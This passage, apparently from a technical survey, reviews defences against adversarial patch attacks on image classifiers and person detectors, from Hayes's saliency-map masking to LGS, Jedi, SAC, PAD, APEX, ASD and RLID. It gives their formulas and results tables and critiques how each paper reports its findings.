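The blind version looks for the patch with a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the predicted label. Hayes observed that influential pixels are thinly spread in ordinary photographs, whereas a patch produces a dense cluster of them. If the attack has succeeded, the predicted label is wrong, so the map shows which pixels led the classifier to predict "toaster".

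The program computes the map by guided backpropagation. VGG-19 contains many units called ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. After classifying the picture, the program sends a signal backwards from the label's score to the pixels. At each ReLU, it applies this rule, where z is the unit's input during classification and s is the signal arriving from above:

signal passed down = s if z > 0 and s > 0, and 0 otherwise

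An ordinary gradient requires only that z > 0. If z is 2 and s is −3, the ordinary gradient passes down −3, while guided backpropagation passes down 0. The map therefore keeps evidence for the label and drops evidence against it.

The program then turns the map into a mask and applies it:

1. Mark every pixel whose saliency is above a threshold µ.
2. Close small gaps between marked pixels, by growing the marked regions (dilation) and then shrinking them again (erosion) with a 2 × 2 block.
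3. Measure the area of each connected region and unmark those smaller than a threshold φ.
4. Close small gaps again.
5. Set all marked pixels to zero and leave the rest of the picture alone.

Closing fills a one-pixel gap between two marked pixels in the same row but not a two-pixel gap. It turns the speckled response over a patch into a solid region large enough to pass the area test in step 3. That test protects ordinary objects because their influential parts are often thin lines. A low φ catches smaller patches but also removes more harmless detail, such as a dog's eyes.

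The printed pseudocode reverses the threshold in step 1, so a program that followed it literally would keep the patch and blank the rest of the picture. A footnote also swaps the names of erosion and dilation, although its formulas are right. The pseudocode repeats the closing operation n times, which has no effect because closing a shape again doesn't change it. Perhaps Hayes meant n dilations followed by n erosions. The paper gives no values for n, µ or φ. It treats the settings like a secret key in cryptography, which the attacker doesn't know even if the method is public, but without them other researchers can't rebuild exactly the same defence.

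Step 5 blanks the region instead of inpainting it. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes both versions as inpainting, but only the non-blind one uses Telea's method. Chiang and colleagues correctly describe the blind version as masking. Because the two versions differ both in how they fill the region and in whether the program is given the patch's location, the gap between their scores doesn't measure how much having to find the patch lowers the score. To measure that, Hayes could have used Telea's method on the masks from the saliency map, or blanked the true region in the non-blind test.

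### Results of the blind version

Hayes tested the blind defence on VGG-19 only. In this comparison, both targeted attacks had to reach 90% confidence:

| Size of patch | Untargeted LaVAN, non-blind | Untargeted LaVAN, blind | Targeted LaVAN, non-blind | Targeted LaVAN, blind | Toaster, non-blind | Toaster, blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.990 | 0.630 | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.959 |
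| 5% | 0.935 | 0.403 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.921 | 0.761 |
| 10% | 0.880 | 0.301 | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.887 | 0.538 |
| 25% | 0.685 | 0.136 | 0.685 | 0.153 | 0.662 | 0.090 |

The blind defence did almost as well against small targeted patches as the non-blind version, which was given the patch's true location. The two scored the same against targeted LaVAN at 5%. The blind defence almost always failed against patches covering a quarter of the picture. Hayes did not measure how much of each patch the masks covered, so it is unclear whether it failed because some of the pattern stayed visible or because the large black areas misled the classifier. The blind repair usually took between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, which for untargeted LaVAN was 10 to 50 times as long as the non-blind repair.

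The untargeted attack was the hardest to stop, although it is the weakest of the three. Hayes explains that the defence relies on strong gradients, and an attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves only weak ones. This agrees with Karmon and colleagues' finding that the patch is not always the only cause of the error. If the patch is only just enough to change the label, much of the evidence for the wrong label may lie elsewhere in the picture, and the map has no dense cluster.

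Attack strength doesn't explain all the results, however. In seven of eight comparisons, accuracy after reconstruction was lower for patches optimised to 99% confidence than for those optimised to 90%, even though the 99% patches should be easier to find if attack strength were the explanation. For targeted LaVAN patches covering 2% of the picture, accuracy was 0.935 at 99% confidence and 0.980 at 90%.

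The blind defence also damages pictures that contain no patch. It lowered VGG-19's top-1 accuracy on them from 74.2% to 65.4%, roughly the level of VGG-11, which has eight fewer layers. Hayes describes this as misclassifying 12% of clean pictures. The drop is 8.8 percentage points, so the 12% must be a share of the pictures that VGG-19 had labelled correctly.

Whether this loss of accuracy on clean pictures is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If all attackers use untargeted LaVAN patches covering 2% of the picture, then among pictures that VGG-19 would otherwise label correctly, the defence saves about 63 labels for every 100 attacked pictures and loses about 12 for every 100 clean ones. It saves more labels than it loses only if at least one picture in six carries a patch. Few systems are likely to face attacks that often, although one successful attack may do more harm than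 many ordinary mistakes. Hayes suggests combining the defence with a separate detector, which could leave most clean pictures untouched.

Chiang and colleagues rebuilt the blind defence and obtained somewhat lower scores than Hayes against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. VGG-19 labelled 56% of attacked pictures correctly with patches of 42 × 42 pixels, 49% with 52 × 52 and 45% with 60 × 60. They describe the smallest patch as 2% of the picture, a size for which Hayes had reported 63%. Chiang and colleagues define their figure over all pictures, while Hayes counts only those that the attack fooled, so the two are not quite comparable. An attack designed to defeat the defence reduced accuracy with the smallest patch from 56% to 13%.

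### Weaknesses of saliency maps

Later researchers criticised the saliency map more than the repair. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) says the map is "not always accurate" in finding the patch. According to the 2022 survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, one reason is that the real object may also be highly active in the map. This would explain at least some of the damage to clean pictures.

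*Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* (2023) raises two more objections. Computing a saliency map requires access to the classifier's weights, and several patches at once produce several salient regions. A defender who runs the classifier has its weights, but someone who uses a classifier through an online service does not, and so cannot use the method. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because the program blanks every region larger than φ. But an attacker could split one patch into several small ones, each below φ, which the program would treat as harmless detail.

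Hayes tested a more extreme version of this idea, in which the attacker knows how the blind defence works but has to guess its settings. The usual attack fails against the defended classifier because the defence blanks the patch as soon as it produces a large enough region in the map, and the attacker then gets no further signal for improving the patch. The attacker therefore has to keep the altered pixels apart. The modified LaVAN attack still changes 2% of the picture's pixels, but it selects them at random within a larger area and breaks up any clusters.

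The defence assumes that the altered pixels form a dense cluster, and its accuracy fell as the attacker spread them out. When they were scattered over an area covering 5% of the picture, they made up 40% of the pixels there and were typically less than two pixels apart. The defence could still join them into a region, and accuracy on the reconstructed pictures was 91.2%. When the area was a quarter of the picture, they were typically about 3.5 pixels apart, too far for a 2 × 2 block to join, and accuracy fell to 29.9%. When they could lie anywhere in the picture, accuracy was 4.6%, compared with 98.0% for the original compact patch.

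Dots spread over a whole picture are no longer a patch, and nobody could put them on a road sign with a single sticker. But Hayes points out that someone who uploads a picture to an online classifier controls every pixel. The defence's weak step is finding the dots. If their locations were known, Telea's method would probably fill them with little trouble, because an isolated pixel is even thinner than the scratches Telea designed it to repair.

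### Tests on infrared pictures

Researchers still use the defence to test new attacks. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, applied it to a version of CLIP that they had adapted to infrared pictures. CLIP compares a picture with written descriptions and chooses the closest match, here from 80 possible labels. Their universal patch is a grid of curved black lines, with sides a quarter of the person's height. In a real infrared picture, cold packs attached to clothing produce the dark lines.

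| Repair | Pictures of people in which the attack succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| None | 94.33% |
| Blind | 45.33% |
| With the location given | 24.67% |

An attack counted as successful if the model chose any label other than "person". The percentages correspond to 283, 136 and 74 pictures out of 300. Both repairs helped, but even with the location given, the model mislabelled about a quarter of the pictures.

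Hu and colleagues describe both defences as image repair and cite Hayes for the method, but they don't name a fill algorithm or give thresholds. They probably had to change the blind version, because guided backpropagation relies on ReLUs and CLIP's ViT-L/14 network uses a smooth activation function instead. They conclude that knowing the patch's location is important, based on the gap of 21 percentage points between the two repairs. But part of that gap may come from the fill if they copied Hayes's original design, in which the blind repair left the hole blank and the guided one used Telea's method.

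The patch may not have caused all the remaining failures either. A repair that erases part of someone's body could itself stop the model from recognising a person. Hu and colleagues could have checked this by repairing the same region in clean pictures, but they report no such test.

They also tested the repairs only against a fixed patch, not one optimised against either repair, so the 24.67% does not show what an attacker who knew about the repair could achieve. They tested adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked pictures, against both kinds of patch. The original patch succeeded against the retrained model in 15.33% of pictures, but a new patch optimised against that model succeeded in 78.00%.

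Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, tried three repairs based on the same defence against a less conspicuous attack. The attacker keeps the outline of a familiar logo and changes its colours and position until the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. The researchers used pairs of visible-light and infrared pictures, and counted an attack as successful if the label changed.

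| What the defence knew about the logo | Success in visible light | Success in infrared | Success in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 67.63% | 78.68% | 65.79% |
| Its centre | 65.26% | 75.00% | 60.53% |
| Nothing | 60.00% | 63.95% | 46.58% |
| Its shape and size | 54.74% | 49.21% | 31.84% |

The repairs helped more in infrared than in visible light. When the logo's shape and size were known, attack success fell by 29 percentage points in infrared but only 13 in visible light. Infrared pictures have less texture, so a smooth or blank area may stand out less in them, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

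The repair that was given the centre of the logo did worse than the one given no information. Having the centre can't by itself make a defence worse, since the defence need not use it. The repairs must therefore have differed in some other way, such as how large a region they removed or what they put in its place, but Zhang and colleagues give no details of either.

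## Finding the patch in the image

Hayes's blind defence looked for the patch in the classifier's saliency map, but in a clean picture that map often highlights the real object. Most later defences search the picture itself for features that are unusual in photographs, such as dense edges or a region with a different compression history. The same search can therefore protect any classifier or object detector. However, gravel, foliage and patterned clothing can have the same features.

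### Dense edges

*Local Gradients Smoothing*, or LGS, relies on the many sharp changes of brightness that early patches pack into a small area. It first computes the length of the image gradient at every pixel, G, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

g = (G − G_min) / (G_max − G_min)

The program then divides g into overlapping windows of 15 × 15 pixels and sets it to zero in every window whose average is 0.1 or less. What remains darkens the picture:

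T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λg)

With λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.3 keeps 31% of its value, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black. LGS therefore weakens the strongest edges in a patch without inpainting.

*Local Gradients Smoothing* reports a test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with Inception v3 and LaVAN patches near the border:

| Defence | No patch | Patch covering 2% | 3% | 4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
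| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| LGS | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.8% | 69.4% |
| Hayes's blind defence | 52.8% | 67.7% | 66.2% | 64.6% |

Under LGS, the patch makes almost no difference to accuracy. Hayes's defence does better on attacked pictures than on clean ones, where it often erases the object. It lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 22.8 percentage points here, compared with 8.8 in Hayes's own test, which used a different network and perhaps different settings.

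LGS lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 4.6 points. Because g is relative to the strongest edge in each picture, even a soft photograph contains pixels with g = 1. A lower λ does less damage but also gives less protection. With λ = 1.5, accuracy was 72.7% on clean pictures and 55.7% with the largest patch.

LGS is weaker against naturalistic patches, which attackers optimise to look like ordinary things such as dogs or flowers. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows an example in which LGS removed edge lines elsewhere in the picture but left the patch.

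### Local entropy

Entropy measures how widely the grey values in a window are spread:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of pixels in grey range k. With 16 ranges, a flat window has an entropy of 0 bits, one that is half black and half white has 1 bit, and one with equal numbers of pixels in every range has 4 bits. Entropy does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so a fine black and white checkerboard has the same entropy as a window split by a straight edge into a black half and a white half. A smooth ramp from black to white has an entropy of 4 bits, although it has no sharp edge.

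Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, use high entropy as the sign of a patch. *SpaNN* (2025), a paper on another patch detector, gives Jedi's procedure as pseudocode:

1. Compute a map of local entropy.
2. Set a threshold with the help of entropy statistics from clean pictures, and discard everything below it.
3. Tidy the map and pass it through an autoencoder, a network that here turns scattered fragments into complete patch shapes.
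4. Apply a second threshold to make the mask, and fill the hole.

Jedi fills the hole by coherence transport, the edge-following relative of Telea's method. Jing and colleagues identify this as Jedi's method, as do Wang, Ni and colleagues in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* also describes Jedi in one place as using black blocks, but this must be a mistake, since the paper's appendix shows Jedi's inpainted pictures.

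Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average and recovers from up to 94% of successful attacks, compared with 75% for LGS. But in later tests by Jing and colleagues, Jedi covered at least half of the patch in no more than 41% of cases for any of the eleven patches, even after they had adjusted its settings for some of them. They attribute this to Jedi's dependence on prior statistics and to the many ordinary regions that have high entropy. For example, an entropy threshold suited to pictures of corridors will probably flag much of a picture of a forest.

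Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) combined the same idea with edge detection and reached an IoU above 88% on pictures that contained patches. This figure doesn't measure how often their method marks a region in a clean picture.

### A network trained to outline patches

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a network to recognise patches instead of choosing a statistic by hand. Their defence, SAC, protects object detectors. It uses a U-Net, a network that gives each pixel a value M̂ between 0 and 1, here the estimated probability that the pixel belongs to a patch. The training penalty for one pixel is

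−[M log M̂ + (1 − M) log(1 − M̂)]

where M is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. For a patch pixel, an output of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs 2.30. The network first trained on 50,000 pictures with noise-like patches of 100 × 100 pixels, with 30% of them swapped at random for their clean versions. In a second round, Liu and colleagues optimised new patches to escape the U-Net and trained it on those.

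Pixels with M̂ above 0.5 form a first mask, which may have gaps. If the patch is a square with sides of s pixels, a second step called shape completion can close them. The program considers every possible s × s square and counts the pixels at which the square and the first mask disagree. It adds the whole square to the final mask if

number of disagreements / s² ≤ γ

If the true patch meets this condition, the final mask is guaranteed to cover all of it.

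Suppose the U-Net finds all of a 100 × 100 patch except ten columns on the left. The true square differs from the mask at 1,000 pixels, or 10% of its area, so it passes with γ = 0.1. But so does every square shifted to the right by up to ten columns, because the mask doesn't show which side the missing columns are on. The final mask is 110 pixels wide and covers ten columns of the image outside the patch.

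In practice, s and the best γ are unknown, so the program tries several sizes, starting with γ = 0.1 and raising it step by step until some square passes. This weakens the guarantee. If the U-Net marks only a 75 × 75 square inside a 100 × 100 patch, the smaller square matches the mask exactly and the search stops. The true patch, which differs from the mask on 44% of its area, stays partly visible. At the other extreme, γ reaches 0.994 in the last round, when a stray 2 × 2 block of pixels in a clean picture is enough to mask a 48 × 48 area.

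Such strays must be rare or harmless, because SAC caused no measurable loss on clean pictures. Liu and colleagues tested it with the detector Faster R-CNN on 1,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

| Defence | mAP, no patch | Patch 75 × 75 | 100 × 100 | 125 × 125 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.0 | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 32.8 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.7 | 45.0 | 40.7 |

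SAC was also tested on APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches. After training on part of it, SAC lowered the attack success rate on the 138 photographs kept for evaluation from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to 3. These counts are too small to distinguish good defences from one another.

SAC's main weakness is its training data. It learned to detect patches that look like noise, so it treats a patch that resembles a real object, such as a dog, as part of the scene. Jing and colleagues found that SAC covered at least half of every noise patch they tried but almost none of the patches in five of six naturalistic designs.

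### Unrelated surroundings and compression

Jing and colleagues looked for properties that a patch should have whatever it depicts. Their defence, PAD, combines two. One is that the surroundings of a patch carry no information about its content, which they measure by mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(u,v) log₂ [ p(u,v) / (p(u) p(v)) ]

Here p(u,v) is the share of positions where window A has grey value u and the neighbouring window B has grey value v. If the two windows are unrelated, p(u,v) equals p(u)p(v) and their mutual information is zero. PAD averages the mutual information between each window and its four neighbours.

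A patch should therefore have a low score, but in the published formulas a high score indicates a patch. The small number of pixels in a window may explain why this works. If two 8 × 8 windows each contain 64 different grey values, every pair (u,v) occurs only once, and counting pairs gives the highest possible score, log₂ 64 = 6 bits, even if both windows are random noise. Two flat windows score 0. If PAD estimates the probabilities this way, its map marks areas with many different grey values, much like an entropy map, and should be similarly unreliable on foliage.

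PAD's other signal is compression. JPEG converts blocks of a picture into frequencies and rounds their strengths to multiples of a step size. With a step of 10, a strength of 37 becomes 40. Compressing the picture again with the same step leaves the 40 alone, but changes a 37 in a patch that someone pasted in afterwards. PAD recompresses the picture at several quality settings and records the squared change at each pixel:

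D = (1/c) Σ (f − f_Q)²

where f and f_Q are the values before and after, and the sum runs over the c colour channels.

PAD rescales both maps, averages them, keeps the top 20% of pixels and removes small specks. To get an exact outline, it uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that divides any picture into regions. PAD paints a region black if the remaining pixels cover more than half of it.

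Jing and colleagues compared the defences on 288 pictures of people, again with Faster R-CNN. "Found" means that the mask covered at least half of the patch:

| Patch | mAP, no defence | SAC, found | SAC, mAP | Jedi, found | Jedi, mAP | PAD, found | PAD, mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, 75 × 75 | 52.5 | 100% | 96.2 | 9% | 94.2 | 100% | 96.4 |
| Printable pattern | 50.4 | 34% | 80.7 | 29% | 61.4 | 86% | 84.6 |
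| Naturalistic | 62.8 | 1% | 62.8 | 36% | 64.3 | 70% | 85.0 |

PAD did best throughout and hardly changed the results on clean pictures. In the first row, Jedi found only 9% of the noise patches but, oddly, still restored nearly all of the detector's performance. Covering less than half of a patch may be enough to disable it. Jing and colleagues suggest a different explanation for a similar result on APRICOT, which is that Jedi resizes the picture for its autoencoder and this disrupts the pattern.

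In these tests, the compression map alone performed almost as well as both maps together. On five patches with the detector YOLOv8n, mAP averaged 84.0 with the compression map alone, 78.6 with the mutual information map alone and 84.4 with both. But pasting a patch into an image file favours the compression map. A printed patch passes through the same camera and compression as the rest of the scene, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is the better signal in that case.

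### APEX

APEX (Wang et al., USENIX Security 2026) combines several of these ideas and fills the hole with LaMa. Its main addition is to search small parts of the picture, because a patch on a distant pedestrian hardly affects statistics computed over a whole street scene but stands out in a crop around that pedestrian.

An object detector normally reports only boxes with a confidence of about 0.5 or more. An attack that hides a person pushes the confidence below that level but seldom close to zero. APEX therefore keeps every person box with a confidence of at least 0.1, merges overlapping boxes and discards those smaller than 16 × 16 pixels. In preliminary tests, the 0.1 threshold caught 97% of the people in the INRIA Person collection but only 81% in COCO. A threshold of 0.025 raised the COCO figure to 94% but left more boxes to process. The search does not cover patches far from any person.

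**Blur heatmap.** APEX blurs each crop, because natural texture fades under blur while the large colour blocks of a patch remain. It computes a mutual information map E and weights it by local entropy H̃, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

heat = E · (1 + 0.5 H̃)

Wang and colleagues also expect mutual information to drop at a patch, but their program marks high values. They do specify that the program counts pixel pairs, so the small-window effect applies here.

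**Boundary heatmap.** The program computes the length G and direction Θ of the gradient at full, half and quarter size. It then applies the Laplacian, which responds to abrupt changes:

B = α_θ |ΔΘ| + α_g |ΔG|

The average over the three sizes is high where edges turn or change strength suddenly. The printed formula subtracts raw angles, so it treats directions of 179° and −179° as 358° apart, although they differ by only 2°. This gives some ordinary edges a false response.

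APEX averages the two heatmaps, keeps the top 15% of pixels and removes small isolated areas. SAM then proposes segments, and APEX accepts those with more than 70% of their area inside the resulting mask. Unless the cleanup adds pixels to the mask, a segment that fills more than about 21% of a crop can't meet this threshold, so APEX can remove a larger patch only if SAM splits it into pieces.

**Fill.** The program enlarges the mask slightly and passes it to LaMa.

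Wang and colleagues tested APEX on five object detectors with eight kinds of patch designed to hide people. They count a patch as found if its IoU with the mask exceeds 0.5:

| Patch | SAC | Jedi | PAD | APEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPatch (printable pattern) | 37.78% | 48.18% | 68.94% | 82.42% |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 9.57% | 8.45% | 48.24% | 71.31% |
| LAP (naturalistic) | 1.42% | 5.68% | 39.98% | 62.33% |
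| QR Code (infrared) | 15.79% | 19.28% | 45.37% | 66.38% |

These recall figures are not comparable with those in the PAD paper. A mask that covers the whole patch and an equally large area around it counts as a success under the PAD paper's scoring but as a failure in these tests. The highest recall in the eight tests was 82.42%, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured 96.73% when choosing the settings, so the pictures used for tuning were probably easier.

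APEX has a smaller lead when the defences are scored on detection accuracy. Against AdvPatch, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 43.8 without a defence, 84.2 with SAC, 85.5 with PAD and 88.5 with APEX. SAC came this close to APEX despite finding fewer than half as many patches. Against LAP patches, the mAP was 18.9 without a defence, 48.9 with SAC, 57.5 with PAD and 65.4 with APEX. SAC improved the mAP despite finding only 1.42% of these patches, perhaps because masks that fail the IoU test can still cover enough of the pattern to weaken it.

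### False alarms

Wang and colleagues count a false positive when the wrongly masked area exceeds 1%, 3% or 5% of the picture. APEX has more false positives at the 1% limit than at the looser limits, so many of its mistakes are small. Removing one component at a time shows where they come from. These are the results for printable patterns:

| Version of APEX | Recall | False positives | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
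| Complete | 82.42% | 5.63% | 88.46 |
| Without boxes | 75.66% | 7.92% | 82.59 |
| Without the blur heatmap | 61.90% | 1.31% | 71.36 |
| Without the boundary heatmap | 93.72% | 23.97% | 80.21 |

Wang and colleagues introduced the boundary heatmap to catch patches that blend into the background, but in this test it mainly reduces false alarms. Without it, APEX finds more patches, which raises its recall, but the detector does worse because APEX also removes parts of the scene.

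The complete system's false positive rate rose to 11.45% with naturalistic patches and 19.46% with infrared ones. All these figures come from pictures that contain patches. Wang and colleagues' main results omit clean pictures, where a false alarm can only do harm. APEX always marks the top 15% of each crop, so even a clean crop has candidates, such as a logo on a shirt, and only the later steps can reject them. LGS, SAC and PAD all have published results on clean pictures.

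Wang and colleagues also pasted patches into paintings of people, many of them abstract. APEX lowered the attack success rate from 71.52% to 17.65%, with a false positive rate of 27.52%. It often marked painted faces as patches, particularly in the mechanistic cubist works. The person detector also missed many of the figures, which left APEX without a box to search.

### Printed patches, speed and known failures

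For a physical test, Wang and colleagues filmed volunteers with a printed 28 cm AdvPatch. At 3 metres, the attack succeeded against the detector YOLOv3 in only 23.38% of cases without a defence, 11.22% with PAD, 2.08% with Jedi and 1.86% with APEX. SAC made no difference. PAD did worse than Jedi because it often covered parts of the person's body. The main test used a plain white shirt. With APEX, the attack's success rate rose to 3.95% with a black shirt, 6.28% with stripes and 6.97% with checks.

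APEX takes 6.94 to 9.21 seconds per picture on one Nvidia A6000 graphics processor, compared with at most 0.28 seconds for SAC and about 4 to 6 for PAD. LaMa accounts for 30% of the time and localisation for most of the rest. Running eight processors on different pictures reduced the average to 1.21 seconds per picture, but each picture still took as long to process. APEX is therefore too slow for a car that has to react to a road sign, though it could still check stored photographs.

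Wang and colleagues list four situations in which APEX fails:

- abstract paintings whose brushwork resembles a patch
- infrared pictures, if the blur setting is too strong
- scenes so dark that people can't see the patch either
- patches shaped like the object the detector is looking for

Every recall and mAP figure for APEX comes from object detectors. For classifiers, Wang and colleagues show one example in which APEX located and removed a LaVAN patch. Classifiers don't produce bounding boxes, so they suggest cropping around the regions that most influence the classifier's prediction. Finding the patch would then depend on the model again, which searching the image itself had avoided.

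### Why masks need a margin

A mask that misses a strip of the patch can have a higher IoU than one that covers the whole patch with a margin, but the missed strip is usually the worse error when the hole will be filled by inpainting. It leaves pixels that the attacker chose in the classifier's input, and the fill is also built from them. With Telea's method and a radius of five pixels, a five-pixel strip supplies all the colour for the first row of the hole along most of that side. LaMa uses more distant parts of the image, but it also uses the strip as context and may continue its pattern into the hole. Even a mask that follows the patch's outline exactly can leave a rim, because camera blur and compression mix the colours at the edge of the patch.

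Wang and colleagues therefore expand APEX's masks, by 1% in the example they show. Without the expansion, the SSIM of the repaired pictures fell from 0.962 to 0.918 and PSNR from 24.7 to 23.2 dB. The effect on detection was smaller, with mAP falling by 1 to 2 points depending on the type of patch. The expansion seems more likely to help by removing the rim than by giving LaMa more context, as Wang and colleagues propose, because a larger hole leaves less of the picture visible.

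The margin around a patch has to stay small relative to both the patch and the object. Adding five pixels on every side makes the masked area 21% larger for a 100 × 100 patch, but for a 10 × 10 patch it removes three times as much background as patch. On a distant pedestrian, that background may be the head. Expanding the mask also enlarges every false detection. A mask that covers part of the object removes evidence the model needs, as happened when PAD covered people's bodies.

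### Unfamiliar patches and patterned clothes

Detectors trained on known patches do much worse on new ones, as SAC's results suggested. Kumar and Agarwal measured this loss for a simpler task, deciding whether a picture contains a patch. They trained a simple classifier on features from a standard network to separate clean pictures from pictures with one particular patch. On new ImageNet pictures with the same patch, the best combination of network and classifier was right 99.0% of the time. When they trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best average accuracy was 76.9%.

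The best network also changed, from VGG16 for familiar patches to the transformer ViT for unfamiliar ones, so a developer who tests only on known patches would pick the wrong network for unfamiliar ones. A defender who trained on many patches at once would probably do better than 76.9%. Such a detector gives no mask, but it could serve as the separate detector that Hayes suggested.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, extend the search to coarser patterns, including ones that cover a whole garment. Their method, ASD, uses the Haar wavelet, which compares the four pixels in each 2 × 2 block. With a and b in the top row and c and d below, it computes

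horizontal: (b + d − a − c)/2

vertical: (c + d − a − b)/2

diagonal: (a + d − b − c)/2

The square root of the sum of their squares is the strength of detail in that block. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a block is 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, its strength is 0.6. ASD smooths these strengths and marks areas above 0.17. It repeats this on a half-size version of the image made from block averages, then on a quarter-size version, adjusting the threshold for each scale. A pattern of broad colour blocks with little fine detail can therefore still stand out at a coarser scale.

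ASD blurs the marked areas instead of filling them. With too many scales, it would mark the outline of a small person and blur the whole figure, so it runs the detector on the original picture and on versions processed with one, two and three scales, then merges the results. Against AdvPatch patterns made without knowledge of the defence, ASD raised Faster R-CNN's average precision from 37.0 to 83.8.

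Zhang and colleagues also tested several defences on videos of people in printed adversarial clothes. One design, AdvTexture, repeats a colourful pattern over the whole garment, and the other, AdvCaT, looks like camouflage. The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision:

| Defence | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| LGS | 0.4 | 98.8 |
| SAC | 60.8 | 5.9 |
| Jedi | 80.4 | 92.9 |
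| ASD | 85.9 | 19.0 |
| Adversarially trained detector | 99.0 | 100.0 |

LGS failed completely on one design and almost solved the other, and SAC and ASD did much better on AdvTexture than on AdvCaT. ASD probably did poorly on AdvCaT because camouflage uses a few muted colours and so has low contrast. Jedi was the only one of these preprocessing methods to do well on both designs. The adversarially trained detector, which had learned from images with faint adversarial noise, did better than all of them without looking for the pattern. Adding ASD to it brought both scores to 100, a gain of one point on AdvTexture. But the clothes were designed to fool the ordinary detector, so the test doesn't measure how well the adversarially trained one resists patterns made for it.

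## Defences that repair the image with generative models

LGS, SAC and PAD darken or blank the region they find, and Jedi fills it with colours from around its edge. A trained network can instead redraw what the patch probably covered, and can also help find the patch. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described locating a patch and then masking or inpainting it as a prevailing defence. Three systems from 2023 to 2025 protect classifiers by locating the patch and filling the region with a trained network.

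### Chen and Wei's network for traffic signs

In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023), Junwen Chen and Xingxing Wei present a network called RLID. An encoder turns the image into features and passes them to three decoders. One decoder traces the outline of the patch, where its appearance differs from the sign around it. Another marks the region where the deeper features are unusually strong, because successive layers tend to amplify an attacker's pixels. Together, their outputs form the mask, and the third decoder fills in the masked region.

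The training penalty for the mask treats the two kinds of error differently. With M = 1 on the patch, M = 0 elsewhere and M̂ the network's output, the penalty for one pixel is

max(M̂ − M, 0) + α · max(M − M̂, 0)

The first part penalises marking a clean pixel and the second penalises missing a patch pixel. Patches usually cover less than 3% of a picture, so with α = 1, a mask that marks nothing has an average penalty of 0.03. With α = 30, its penalty would be 0.9, almost as high as for marking the whole picture.

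Before the third decoder draws the fill, it rescales the features under the patch so that their mean μ and standard deviation σ match those of a ring around it:

z' = σ_ring · (z − μ_patch) / σ_patch + μ_ring

Suppose the features under the patch have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while those in the ring have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A value of 1.2 under the patch then becomes 0.3. This removes the patch's unusual strength but not its pattern, since values above the patch's average stay above average. The fill can therefore depend on what the attacker drew, which cannot happen with Telea's method if the mask is correct. Taking the mean and standard deviation from the ring instead of the whole picture raised accuracy from 87.4% to 92.9% in one test, presumably because the background of a photograph has little in common with the sign.

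Training the fill uses three further penalties: the pixel difference from the clean picture, an adversarial loss like the one in context encoders, and the difference between the features that the VGG19 network extracts from the repaired and clean pictures. The last penalty gives more weight to deeper layers, where any remaining effect of the attack should be strongest.

Despite the paper's title, training everything together did not work well. Filling a hole needs detailed features, while locating a patch pushes them towards yes-or-no values. Chen and Wei therefore train in four stages:

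1. Train a temporary encoder with the two locating decoders.
2. Train the final encoder and the filling decoder, using masks from the temporary encoder.
3. Freeze the final encoder and adjust the locating decoders to it.
4. Freeze those as well and adjust the filling decoder to the new masks.

They tested RLID on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, with 2,500 pictures for training and 800 for testing. The patches covered 5% of each picture. Two attacks, LaVAN and AdvP (Brown and colleagues' method), optimise a pattern. The third puts ordinary-looking stickers where they do most harm. Accuracy on attacked pictures in this table is the average over the three attacks:

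| Classifier | Clean, no defence | Clean, RLID | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, RLID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 97.4% | 95.5% | 41.8% | 89.9% |
| Inception v3 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 21.2% | 86.3% |
| VGG19 | 97.0% | 96.4% | 26.0% | 85.2% |

Across all three classifiers, RLID raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 29.7% to 87.1%, the 57-point gain reported in the abstract. The abstract's 37-point figure for earlier defences applies only to the best of them, feature norm clipping, which limits the strength of features inside the classifier without repairing the image. LGS gained 35 points and Hayes's defence gained 17.

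RLID is probably less effective than these results suggest, because Chen and Wei trained it on pictures with the same kinds of patch as the test pictures. They say that it does much worse on patches with a very different shape or smoother edges, but give no figures. This would make sense if the network relies mainly on outlines. Under AdvP, ResNet-50's accuracy was 91.8% with the outline decoder alone and 92.9% with both decoders, a difference of nine pictures out of 800. Chen and Wei conclude that neither decoder does as well alone as the two together, but they report no test of the region decoder alone.

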